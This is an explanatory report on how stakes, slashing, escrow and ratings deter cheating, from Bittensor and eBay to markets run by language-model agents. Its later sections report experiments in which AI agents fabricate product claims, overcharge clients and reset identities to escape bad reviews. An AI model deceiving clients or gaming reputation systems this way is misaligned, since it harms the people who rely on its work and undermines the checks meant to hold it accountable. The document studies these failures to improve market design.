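In the Bittensor network, judges' influence depends on their stake. The network consists of *subnets*, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as translation or answering prompts. *Miners* do the work, and the judges, called *validators*, test and score the miners. The network creates new tokens, called TAO, and shares them out according to the scores. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that 41 per cent of these tokens went to miners, 41 per cent to validators and 18 per cent to the subnet's creator.

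Nobody knows the correct score for a translation, so the network compares each validator with the others. It takes the stake-weighted median score for each miner and cuts back scores that are far from it. Suppose five validators with equal stakes score a miner at 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The median is 0.2, so the 0.9 counts as 0.2, which limits how much a validator can favour a friend's miner. But if the validator that gave the 0.9 held 60 per cent of the stake, the median would be 0.9.

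A validator that often disagrees with the median earns less in future but keeps its stake. The system is meant to withstand collusion by validators that together hold less than half the stake. Sun and colleagues add that this protects honest validators' share of the rewards under certain conditions but doesn't establish that truthful scoring is the most profitable strategy.

Rewarding validators for agreeing with the median also rewards copying. Testing hundreds of miners costs money, and an honest validator's scores will sometimes differ from the median by chance. A validator that copied the previous median would avoid that cost and might agree with the others more closely than an honest one. If many validators did this, the scores would depend on the few that still tested miners.

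Bittensor introduced *commit-reveal* to make copying harder. Validators submit their scores in sealed form, and the network reveals them later, so a copier has only old scores to use. This makes copying less profitable only if the miners' performance changes in the meantime. In a subnet where the same miners stay on top for months, old scores remain nearly as good as new ones. Lui and Sun also suggest discouraging copying by paying validators more for the quality of their scores, but they measure quality by agreement with the median, which a copier can achieve.

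Lui and Sun analysed 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could have controlled a majority of the stake by colluding. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated on average.

Wallets don't correspond one-to-one with people, so these shares are an imperfect measure of who has control. One person may own many wallets, which would make control even more concentrated than it appears. But a validator's stake may come from thousands of delegators, TAO holders who back it in exchange for part of its earnings and could withdraw their support if it misbehaved.

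Lui and Sun also found that a miner's rewards correlated more strongly with its stake than with its performance. The correlation was about 0.5 to 0.8 for stake in most subnets, and only 0.1 to 0.3 for performance. They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. But high rewards may instead lead to large stakes, if good miners leave their earnings staked. Lui and Sun's performance measure also has a limit, since it records how far validators agreed about a miner, which isn't the same as the quality of its work.

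A study of Bittensor proposes capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, which made a majority harder to assemble in the study's tests. A large holder could get around the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets, unless Bittensor verified who owned them. The study's data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets, so concentration may be different now.

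### Slashing where a program can prove the fault

EigenLayer, the largest system for restaking on Ethereum, operated for some time without slashing, the penalty its design depended on. It activated slashing on 17 April 2025, when it had more than 190 services and 80,000 stakers, according to The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17* (2025). Each service sets its own conditions for slashing, and the *operators* that do the work choose whether to accept them, so some services may not put anyone's stake at risk. There appears to be no public count of slashings on EigenLayer since then.

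The same release has each operator divide its stake among services, and only one service can slash each part, as EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* explains. An operator with $100 could pledge $33 to each of three services, but it can no longer pledge the whole $100 to all three. This prevents it from robbing several services that rely on the same deposit.

The change doesn't remove the danger of shared faults, which Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío modelled in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026). If all three services run on the same faulty software, the operator in the example can lose all three parts of the stake at once, but the claims total only $100. With a reused stake, the claims would total $300 against the same $100. In simulations with strong common faults, allowing more reuse multiplied rewards by 2.5 and the average loss in the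 worst 1 per cent of cases by 3.8. The simulations used invented data, so they describe how the risk grows but don't measure how often it occurs.

Ethereum has a much longer record. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found 248 slashings from the network's start to 15 May 2023. Of these, 230 were for contradictory votes and 18 for proposing two entries at once. The network identified 81 per cent of the violations within ten *slots*, or about two minutes. An agent market can't judge whether a translation is good as quickly or with as much certainty.

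By September 2025, fewer than 500 validators had still ever been slashed, compared with more than 1.2 million active ones, according to Cryptonewz (2025). The recent cases look more like accidents than attacks. Routine maintenance at Ankr triggered one group of that month's slashings. Investigators suspected that a duplicate setup caused a second group, whose validators had moved from a different provider two months earlier.

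No complete list sorts the slashings by cause. If Rated's counts cover the same period, Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse together account for 207, more than two fifths of the total. Both were probably careless rather than dishonest. The causes of the rest are less clear.

The losses can also be small. One validator in the September incident, backed by 2,020 ether, lost about 0.3 ether, or $1,300.

The low count doesn't measure how many attacks slashing has prevented. A single validator has little to gain from signing two contradictory votes, because it would need many others to join in to endanger the ledger. Most operators would therefore avoid the fault even if it carried no penalty. An agent that fakes a forklift report, by contrast, saves $6 without anyone's help, so Ethereum's low slashing rate can't be used to predict how often agents would cheat with a stake at risk.

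## What happened in human marketplaces that had both guarantees and ratings?

eBay, the American online marketplace, relied on ratings for years before it added a refund guarantee for buyers. Its history is the closest thing to a direct test of what a financial penalty does to a reputation system that is already running. No agent platform has provided such a test yet.

### eBay adds a refund

Under the guarantee, a buyer whose item didn't match its description could get a full refund, including shipping, and the seller had to pay the return postage. eBay also gave a badge to sellers with good records, who could charge more than other sellers. In *Reputation and Regulations*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) found that this premium shrank under the guarantee. Low-quality sellers left at a higher rate, and sellers' quality improved. The researchers estimate that the guarantee raised total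 welfare, the combined gain to everyone who trades, by 2.9 per cent.

Saeedi explains the mechanism in Carnegie Mellon University's *What Is the Best Way To Protect Consumers Online?*. Sellers with poor records had been able to survive on eBay, but they couldn't afford frequent returns. Those who stayed had a reason to stop exaggerating, because an exaggeration could now cost them the sale and the postage both ways. The number of claims didn't rise much, presumably because buyers had less to complain about.

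eBay did not choose at random which sellers to cover, so other changes at the time may explain part of the improvement. The welfare figure also depends on how the researchers modelled people's choices.

To see why the premium fell, suppose an item is worth $100 if it matches its description and nothing otherwise. Sellers with a badge misdescribe the item in 1 per cent of sales, and other sellers in 5 per cent on average. Without a guarantee, buyers will pay $99 to a seller with a badge and $95 to one without. If a guarantee lets cheated buyers recover $80 on average, because some never claim, the two prices become $99.80 and $99, and the premium drops from $4 to 80 cents.

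The guarantee also separates good sellers from bad ones among those without a badge. Before the guarantee, a careful newcomer who failed 1 per cent of the time and a careless seller who failed 20 per cent both got $95, because buyers couldn't tell them apart. Now both get $99, but refunds cost the newcomer an average of 80 cents per sale and the careless seller $16, before postage. Ratings would eventually have exposed the careless seller too, but only after enough buyers had lost money and left bad ratings.

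A refund puts the seller's fee at risk, as escrow does, and the return postage acts as a small additional stake. But a smaller premium for badge holders gives them less to lose, which is the side effect of stakes that Gatta and colleagues warn about. Quality on eBay still rose, so the direct cost of refunds seems to have outweighed this effect.

### Where a good name is enough

Other guarantees on eBay also partly replaced reputation. *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, by Che, Katayama and colleagues, found that a warranty raised the price of used cars auctioned on the site, but by less when the seller had a more established reputation. Experienced buyers were willing to pay less for a warranty than novices were, perhaps because they were better at judging cars and sellers themselves.

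Sellers of Pokémon cards can grade a card's condition themselves for free or pay an outside company to grade it. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, by Kido and Ohtsubo, covers 960,029 listings. Sellers made no claim about condition in 63 per cent of them, graded the card themselves in 33 per cent and used an outside grader in 4 per cent. Self-grading was most common for cheap cards from sellers with good reputations, and outside grading was most common for expensive cards from sellers with weaker reputations.

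Kido and Ohtsubo explain this with a model in which a false claim damages the seller's reputation. Suppose buyers value a good card at *V* and a bad one at nothing, and 30 per cent of cards are good. A seller with a bad card gets 0.3*V* by making no claim. Lying brings in *V* but costs the seller *L* in future profits. Honesty therefore pays as long as *V* is less than *L*/0.7. Above that limit, buyers only partly believe the seller's word, and if the card is valuable enough, a seller with a good one does better to pay for grading. With a grading fee of $20, the limits are:

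| Future profit lost by lying | Buyers fully believe the seller up to | Grading is worth paying for above |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | $10 | $38.57 |
| $35 | $50 | $78.57 |

A reputation thus works like collateral of limited size. As the model predicts, outside grading took over at a higher card value for sellers with better reputations. However, the data can't rule out other explanations, such as established sellers being better at judging cards. The model also doesn't explain why sellers with better reputations got lower prices for cards graded by an outside company.

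### What a name was worth on its own

In eBay's early years, buyers normally paid first and waited for the goods. Escrow services existed, but few people used them, so a seller's record was most buyers' main protection. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured what that record was worth. Co-author John Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay and had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. He opened seven new accounts, prepared matched pairs of postcard lots, and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell from his established account and which from a new one.

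Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more to the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The established name sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new ones 56 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the premium is wide, from a discount of 1 per cent to a premium of about 19 per cent. Some of the premium may have come from repeat customers. At least 23 of the 137 people who bid on the established name's lots had bought from Swanson before, compared with 13 of the 121 who bid on the new names' lots.

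A premium of that size deters fraud only weakly. A seller who took $15, sent nothing and returned under a new name would have to lose $1.20 on each of 13 later sales to wipe out the gain, though the lower sales rate would add to the cost. But the new names did not recover quickly, earning up to 17 positive ratings each over twelve weeks with no measurable gain in what buyers would pay.

Resnick and colleagues then gave some of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and sold another 35 matched pairs. The negative ratings had no detectable effect on price, but they should have worried buyers. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints had a problem in 0.71 per cent of their next sales, compared with 2.5 per cent for similar sellers with exactly one neutral or negative rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score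 on the listing, which one complaint barely changed. The test was also small, and the complaints may have looked suspicious because they came from accounts with no ratings of their own.

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) followed the same eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. A seller's weekly sales were growing by about 5 per cent before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8 per cent after it. Further negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did less damage. Sellers may have taken less care once their record was no longer perfect, because they had less to protect.

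Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and those who left received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. Sellers who plan to quit have little reason to protect their reputations, which would explain the pattern. But some may have quit because of the negative ratings, and others may have had an illness or a failing business that led to both the ratings and the exit.

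*Reputation and adverse selection* (Saeedi, 2019) estimates that without a reputation system, eBay sellers' profits would fall by 66 per cent and buyers' gains by 35 per cent. The 2.9 per cent gain from the guarantee comes from a different model, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from ratings and that the guarantee was a useful addition.

### Better conduct or fewer bad sellers?

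Ratings can improve a market by making sellers behave better or by driving out bad ones. A rule change at eBay in May 2008 helps to separate these two effects. Until then, a seller could respond to a complaint by giving the buyer a negative rating, so buyers had reason not to complain. eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, and quality improved.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49 to 77 per cent of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing business. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that sellers did not leave at a higher rate and concluded that they mainly tried harder. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first study's figure includes sellers who stayed but lost business. If a poor seller's sales fall from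 a hundred a month to ten, buyers meet that seller much less often even though the seller has not left.

### When nearly everybody scores 99 per cent

*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) found that the average eBay seller had 99.3 per cent positive ratings and the median seller had 100 per cent. Dispute records suggest that ratings had not driven out all the bad sellers. *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (Digitopoly, 2014) reports that American buyers made 44 million purchases on eBay in October 2011. They left negative ratings for 0.39 per cent of these purchases (about 172,000) but opened formal disputes over 1 per cent (about 440,000).

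Many unhappy buyers left eBay. Buyers who never returned were much less likely to have rated their purchase, so the ratings came disproportionately from satisfied customers. Nosko and Tadelis propose dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, so that a missing rating counts against the seller. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and receive no complaints, but one gets 90 positive ratings and the other 50. Both get a perfect score under the usual method, but they score 90 and 50 per cent under the proposed one.

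Scores can also drift upwards over time. *Reputation Inflation* (2018), a study of an online labour market by Filippas, Horton and Golden, describes how this happens. Clients don't want to harm the workers they rate, and a rating does harm only if it is worse than what others receive. As the average rises, a four-star rating that once seemed kind starts to make the worker less likely to be hired. More clients then give five stars, which raises the average again. The paper concludes that ratings lose their effect because clients know that low ones hurt workers.

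High scores can still be informative. At the US Federal Trade Commission's *The “Sharing” Economy Workshop* (2015), the economist Andrey Fradkin, who worked part-time for Airbnb, described data from the company. Guests gave five stars in 74 per cent of their reviews. In answers that hosts never saw, 97 per cent said they would recommend the place, and those who wouldn't had usually given fewer than five stars in public. Airbnb also held each guest's payment in escrow until the stay had begun, so guests weren't relying on the stars alone.

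eBay eventually removed most buyer reports from the criteria for its badge and used more of its own administrative data. Sellers then put more effort into whatever the new criteria measured, according to Hui, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, and could aim more precisely at the minimum needed to qualify. Buyers valued the badge more in the parts of the market where the administrative data agreed more closely with buyers' own reports. Sales also seemed to shift towards large sellers.

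### Protection that attracted cheats

Buyer protection seems to have backfired in the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese counterpart of eBay. *More Trusting, Less Trust?* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that stronger protection went with less favourable ratings of sellers. In the paper's model, some sellers are always honest and others cheat when it is profitable. Protection makes buyers more willing to deal with strangers, which can attract more of the opportunistic sellers and encourage them to cheat more often.

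Eachnet's results most likely differed from eBay's because on eBay the seller paid for the refund. If a market refunds the forklift client from its own funds and can't recover the money, the agent still keeps $10 for a fake. The refund also makes clients less careful, so the agent finds more of them to cheat. A shared insurance pool for agent markets would have the same weakness as Eachnet's protection unless the money came from the agent at fault.

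The Eachnet evidence is also inconclusive. Buyers who can claim compensation have more reason to report a problem, so some of the fall in ratings may reflect more complaints about the same conduct.

### Drug markets without courts

Buyers on darknet markets, hidden websites that mostly sell illegal drugs, can't sue anyone. They usually don't know the seller's name, and they pay in bitcoin. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) studied the two largest of these markets, Agora and Evolution, which accounted for more than 90 per cent of darknet trade in 2014 and 2015. Both had star ratings, and sellers could offer escrow, in which the market held the payment until the buyer confirmed delivery.

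If the buyer said nothing, the darknet market paid the seller automatically after a few weeks. This protected sellers from buyers who kept the drugs and stayed silent, but a cheated buyer had to complain in time. ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard for agents, instead refunds the client at the deadline.

Sellers could also refuse escrow and require payment before shipping, and buyers were more likely to accept this from a seller with a long record. Payment in advance meant the seller didn't have to wait for the money or trust the market to hold it, but the buyer's only protection was the seller's wish to keep trading. In April 2012, Tony76, a highly rated seller on an earlier market called Silk Road, took many prepaid orders during a sale and vanished without delivering them. His ratings made the theft possible, because buyers wouldn't have paid a newcomer in advance.

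Escrow would have protected those buyers from Tony76, but it lets a market's administrators steal the money they hold. In mid-March 2015 Evolution stopped letting users withdraw their bitcoins, blaming technical problems, and froze the escrow accounts. Traders took two or three days to realise what was happening, and within a week the site was gone. Its administrators had taken about 130,000 bitcoins, then worth around $34 million. Evolution held so much money partly because it was the largest market and had a reputation for stability and professionalism.

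The theft also created a natural experiment, because sellers who moved to Agora had to open new accounts and lost their ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert could still follow them because each seller kept the same public encryption key. Before the move, these sellers most often had ratings of 99.5 or above. A month after the move, their most common rating was about 93, which put them in the bottom 15 per cent.

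The sellers' prices fell by up to 9 per cent on average. The gap was widest after seven to nine weeks and had closed after twelve or thirteen, about as long as a new seller normally takes to build a good rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate the lost revenue at $4,800 per seller. Studies of legal markets, including Cabral and Hortaçsu's and a 2014 paper by Cai and colleagues, have often found smaller effects, which fits the idea that a reputation is worth more where there are no courts.

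That $4,800 is a rare estimate of a re-entry cost in a real market. It would deter a seller from stealing $1,000 of prepaid orders but not $10,000. Escrow can reduce the amount a seller can steal to less than the cost of starting again, so the two mechanisms work better together.

The estimate has some limits. Only about a tenth of Evolution's sellers moved to Agora, and they had better ratings than most. Some may have cut their prices to win customers in an unfamiliar market, whatever their rating. A careful buyer could also have recognised an old seller's new account by the shared encryption key. A seller hiding from a past scam would have to change keys as well, and might lose more.

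### What carries over to agents

Human sellers take months to rebuild a reputation because they have to find goods, post them and wait for buyers to respond. An agent that does small digital jobs could collect several hundred ratings in a few days, so it might recover much faster than Evolution's sellers did. Agent markets could slow this recovery by giving more weight to large jobs or limiting how quickly a score can rise, though this would also slow honest newcomers.

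Human markets never fully controlled multiple identities either. Swanson ran eight eBay accounts for the postcard experiment, and no bidder gave any sign of noticing. But he had to write each listing in a different style and answer each account's email, and an agent's principal could automate both tasks.

eBay's guarantee also relied on eBay being able to make sellers pay after the sale and to remove those who wouldn't. On an open blockchain nobody has that power, so a refund has to come from money that the agent can't reach, which means escrow, a stake or both.

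The goods differ too. An eBay buyer who claims a refund gives up the item, but a client can return a forklift report and keep a copy. A refund policy as generous as eBay's would therefore lead to more false claims in an agent market, which would need a better evaluator to reject them.

Missing ratings may be less of a problem when the clients are AI agents. Only about half of eBay's early buyers left a rating, mostly out of courtesy, but an agent could rate every job automatically with almost no effort. It would also have no reason to feel awkward about giving a low score, unless its language model had learned that politeness from people.

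## Do AI agents behave better when a stake or a reputation is on the line?

When an eBay seller has to pay for a refund, the person who exaggerated the listing usually loses the money. With an AI agent, the principal owns the stake and keeps the earnings, but a language model decides whether to research forklift prices or invent them. The model loses no money when an evaluator slashes the stake.

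### Who feels the penalty?

A penalty can still change the agent's behaviour, through either the model or the principal. The model may take the penalty into account while it works, for example because its instructions tell it to maximise profit. It can do so only if it has information about the stake and recognises that a fake would put the stake at risk. An agent that receives only the client's order and a web browser hasn't been told that its principal has $12 locked in a smart contract.

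The principal can respond to a stake even if the model doesn't know about it. Suppose the principal can give the forklift agent careful or hasty instructions, and hasty ones lead it to fake three reports in ten. Clients pay in advance, and the evaluator catches half the fakes. With a $6 stake, each fake saves $6 and costs $3 on average, so hasty instructions earn the principal an extra 90 cents per job. With a $20 stake, each fake costs $10 on average, so hasty instructions lose the principal $1.20 per job. A principal who notices the loss can rewrite the instructions, retrain the model or replace it. But this takes time, and clients cheated in the meantime still have fake reports.

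Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated markets in which neither response is possible, because every agent follows a fixed script, such as "honest" or "deceptive". They measured welfare, roughly the agents' total payoff, and "toxicity", the average probability that an accepted interaction was harmful. They then varied one rule at a time, with five runs per setting:

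| Rule | Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on transactions | From none to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136 to 72 |
| Random audits | From none to half of interactions | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
| Fading of old reputation | From none to 30% per period | 0.292 to 0.303 | 118 to 108 |
| Charging agents for expected harm | From none to all of it | 0.315 to 0.315 | 262 to −68 |
| Suspending agents above a toxicity limit | Limit cut from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147 to 109 |
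| The same | Limit cut from 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 to 0.335 | 109 to 38 |

Taxes, audits and charges for harm lowered welfare without reducing toxicity, because they took money from agents that couldn't change their behaviour. A moderate suspension threshold was the only change that clearly reduced toxicity, probably because it removes agents instead of trying to change their behaviour. It also lowered welfare by about a quarter, and a stricter threshold made both toxicity and welfare worse.

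Aiersilan and Savitt also report that a strict package of rules cut welfare by 40 per cent without lowering toxicity. That comparison is less reliable because the strictly governed market also had two extra badly behaved agents and different payoffs. Their framework includes staking, but none of the tests in the table varied it. With scripted agents, slashing would probably have worked like another tax. In a companion experiment where the standard for accepting interactions could adapt, charging for harm reduced toxicity by 34 per cent and welfare recovered. Penalties therefore work only if something in the market can respond to them, and the experiments with language models test whether the model does.

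### Does a language model react when its rating falls?

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had language models act as sellers and write product listings for an online market. They used two open models (Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B) and two closed ones (GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash). Each seller saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, and could add other claims. The researchers counted an added claim as a fabrication if the product's full record didn't support it.

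Telling the models to be honest did little. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims they added were still false, depending on the model. Lying also helped sellers, because language models acting as buyers usually preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one. Even the most sceptical buyer, Gemma, chose the dishonest listing 80 per cent of the time when it contained a single invented feature.

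The platform in this market can't check claims. It sees only complaints, and some of those come from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a reputation penalty that works with this limited information:

1. After each round, the platform calculates the seller's complaint rate, *D*.
2. It ignores complaints up to a tolerance, *τ*, of about 7.5 per cent.
3. It multiplies the excess by a base penalty, *c*, and by 1 + 3.6*r*, where *r* is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1.
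4. It lets the reputation recover part of the way towards 1, at a rate *ρ*, and then subtracts the penalty.
5. It shows the seller the new reputation as a star rating. A lower rating brings fewer buyers.

As a formula, the new reputation is

*r* + *ρ*(1 − *r*) − *c*(1 + 3.6*r*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

kept between 0 and 1. Suppose *c* is 1 and a fifth of a seller's buyers complain, which is 12.5 percentage points above the tolerance. A seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.575 and drops from five stars to about two. A seller that starts at two and a half stars loses 0.35, before any recovery. An honest seller with 5 per cent of mistaken complaints loses nothing.

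The penalty is harsher for trusted sellers because buyers scrutinise their claims less, so each lie produces fewer complaints. Shang and colleagues' slashing rule for AI services is instead gentler on providers with clean records, on the grounds that a clean record suggests a fault was an accident. The platform can't observe how much trust suppresses complaints, so the harsher penalty relies on an assumed rate.

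In simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 89 per cent without the tolerance and 91 per cent under a flat penalty. Buyers also benefited when a liar's rating fell, even if the liar kept lying, because fewer people bought from it.

Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the market to test whether the penalty changed what sellers wrote. Each version had 30 sellers and ran for six rounds, and the researchers repeated the comparison in 30 randomly drawn markets.

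| Does lying lower the rating? | Note to the seller | Change in the share of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | Neutral reminder to review its work | Almost none |
| Yes | The same neutral reminder | Almost none |
| Yes | Warning that its rating and sales had fallen | Down 57 and 62 points on the open models, 17 and 34 on the closed ones |

The third row matters most for agent markets. Those sellers could see their star ratings, and their instructions said that sales depended on reputation. They lost both reputation and sales but kept fabricating claims. A principal might have noticed the lost sales and stepped in, but the models did not identify their false claims as the cause.

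The warning in the last row made the difference. Yang and colleagues interpret the result as self-interest, because sellers received the warning only after their ratings had fallen. But the warning also included the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round", so some of the effect may be obedience. Researchers could test this by sending the same warning to sellers whose ratings hadn't fallen. They could also test whether an honest seller who receives a run of unfair complaints would delete true claims.

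Sellers who received the warning only once after each fall in their ratings went back to lying as the ratings recovered. Keeping a version of the warning in their instructions held false claims to about 16 per cent for Gemma and 20 per cent for Llama.

Explaining the rule in advance was less effective than the warning. One group of sellers read in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower rating and fewer buyers. Many then wrote that they were correcting a mistake, but about half of their added claims were still false, compared with between 6 and 31 per cent with the warning. A market therefore shouldn't judge an agent's response to a penalty by the agent's stated reasons.

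Someone has to show the model such a warning. The platform could send it as a notification, but the principal controls what the agent reads. If the penalty for lying is lost sales, the principal has a reason to pass the warning on and make sure the model reacts to it.

### Why didn't agents punish bad sellers?

A seller with a bad record loses business only if clients act on that record. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both sides of a market for expert services, such as car repairs. Four sellers compete for four clients. Each client is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the seller can tell which. A small treatment costs the seller $2 and fixes only small problems, while a big treatment costs $6 and fixes both. A client who enters the market pays the seller whether or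 not the problem is solved, and gains $10 if it is. A client who stays out receives $1.60.

In the repeated version, the same agents met for 16 rounds. In some markets, clients could recognise each seller from round to round. In others, the researchers shuffled the sellers' labels. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets in each condition, varied the sellers' instructions, and compared the results with a 2011 experiment on people. The table shows how often clients with a big problem got the small treatment:

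| Sellers | Labels shuffled | Sellers recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

Being recognisable made sellers with no stated goal somewhat more honest, and their clients' combined earnings over the 16 rounds rose from $103 to $184. But when sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, making them recognisable reduced clients' earnings from $160 to $55, below the $102 they would have made by staying out. The clients mostly looked for low prices and kept returning to sellers that had cheated them.

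Two features of the test made it harder for reputation to keep agents honest. Each client knew only its own history, so a cheated client couldn't warn the others. Everyone also knew which round was the last, which in theory removes the incentive to protect a reputation even in the first round. Reputation might work better in a market with a public record and no fixed end, provided clients used the record.

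Another rule made treatments verifiable, so that a seller could charge only for the treatment it performed. This prevents overcharging but still lets a seller give the wrong treatment. In theory, the rule should help clients find honest sellers. They should choose a seller that charges $3 for the small treatment and $7 for the big one, because it earns $1 either way and has no reason to lie. The GPT-5.1 clients went for low prices instead. When sellers had no stated goal, the share of possible gains that the market achieved fell under the rule from 47 to 9 per cent with shuffled labels, and from 78 to 50 per cent with recognisable sellers. Human markets had improved under the same rule. It did help in two GPT-5.1 markets, one where recognisable sellers were maximising their own payoff and one where sellers with shuffled labels were maximising the joint payoff.

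Erlei and Meub also tested liability, a rule that forced sellers to solve the client's problem, but only in single-round games, with 50 markets per condition. Every client entered the market under liability. Without any rule, clients entered only if the sellers' goal was to maximise the joint payoff. This result doesn't show whether stakes work, because liable sellers never had to weigh a fine against the gain from cheating. The closest equivalent to this rule in an agent market is a program that accepts work only if it passes a test. Sellers with no stated goal still overcharged under liability whenever they could.

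By far the biggest improvement came from a single sentence in the sellers' instructions telling them to care about fairness. In a real market, the principal would write that sentence. But the resulting honesty lowered earnings. Where clients could recognise sellers, the four sellers told to care about fairness earned about $59 between them over 16 rounds, while the four with no stated goal earned about $139. If prices and demand stayed the same, a principal interested only in money would choose the fairness instruction only if cheating cost each seller at least $20 more over the 16 rounds. A stake could impose that cost even if the stake played no part in the model's reasoning.

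### Adding a stake to ratings

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a market that had only ratings with one that also had stakes. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good item cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller therefore made a profit of $6 on a poor item advertised as good, but only $4 on a good item sold honestly. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

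In the market with stakes, a seller could back its claim that an item was good with $8. A buyer who received a poor item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a share *p* of backed fakes, a fake earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, so honesty pays better when *p* is above a quarter. These are averages from five runs of each market:

| Per run | Ratings only | Ratings and optional stakes |
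|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor items sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Fakes fell from 13 to 3 per cent of sales, and both sides were better off. In an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues, language models selling to people also cheated less when they could back their claims with a stake.

However, the experiment compares a stake with a reputation that had no financial effect. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item at a fixed price, whatever the seller's record. A seller could have made $54 a round by spending its whole budget on fakes, compared with $16 by selling only good items honestly. The sellers in the ratings-only market averaged about $12. They may have believed their instructions, which said that a higher rating might attract more buyers, or GPT-4o's training may have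 made it reluctant to lie.

The stakes had a similar loophole. They were optional, and buyers also bought items without them, so a seller could have kept selling unbacked fakes at no risk. The reported profits suggest that no seller ever lost a stake. The 14 fakes per run earned $84, or exactly $6 each, which is what a fake earns when nobody challenges it successfully, and the buyers' gains are consistent with this. So the sellers apparently cheated less because they had read about the penalty.

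The result from Lei and colleagues differs from that of Yang and colleagues' listings market, where about half of the added claims were still false when the penalty was described. This may be because Lei and colleagues' instructions stated the exact profit and loss from each choice. A more capable model might respond better to a stake because it can calculate the payoffs, but it would also be more likely to notice that unbacked fakes sell just as well.

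The amount of cheating also varied widely under the same rules. In another set of ratings-only runs, sellers listed 132 fakes per run instead of 46. The researchers interviewed the sellers in those runs, but the questions didn't stay in the sellers' memory, so the interviews probably don't explain the gap. In runs where sellers could talk to one another and read messages about rising fees, a price war or debt, there were only 7 to 10 fakes. Adding stakes cut fakes to none in the fee runs and one in the debt runs, but only from 10 to 8 in the price-war runs. The fall from 46 to 14 in the main comparison is encouraging, but this variation makes it an unreliable estimate of how much a stake would reduce cheating elsewhere.

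The interviews suggest that the models understood the usual ways to exploit a reputation system. Every seller said it would sell poor items if the current round were the last. Sellers asked to imagine that they had many bad reviews for fraud chose to start again under a new identity 63 per cent of the time. These questions were hypothetical and had two possible answers, but sellers also reset their identities in the market itself, about once each per run.

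Lei and colleagues did not test stakes without ratings, so their results can't show whether a stake strengthens or weakens the effect of a reputation, the question that arises from Gatta and colleagues' model.

### Can agents judge one another's work?

Stakes and ratings both depend on somebody judging the work correctly. In the experiment by Lei and colleagues, buyers learned the true quality of every item for free. *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) studies a more realistic case in a simulated market called Diagon, where 25 agents from five model families hire one another for real tasks such as coding and looking up data. The agent that wins a job chooses how powerful a model to use and how much effort to spend, so it can save money by doing the work badly.

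The buyer in Diagon must pay at least half the agreed price and decides how much of the rest to pay after inspecting the work. This resembles an escrow in which the client is the evaluator but can withhold at most half the money. Such a rule would fail on the $10 forklift job, because faking the work would earn at least $5 and doing it honestly would earn at most $4, but Diagon's tasks carry much larger rewards relative to their costs.

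Both agents' records show what share of the price the buyer paid. An agent that often underpays gets a bad reputation as a buyer, which should discourage it from cheating its suppliers. But the supplier's record suffers equally, and a later client can't tell from the number whether the work was poor or the buyer was stingy.

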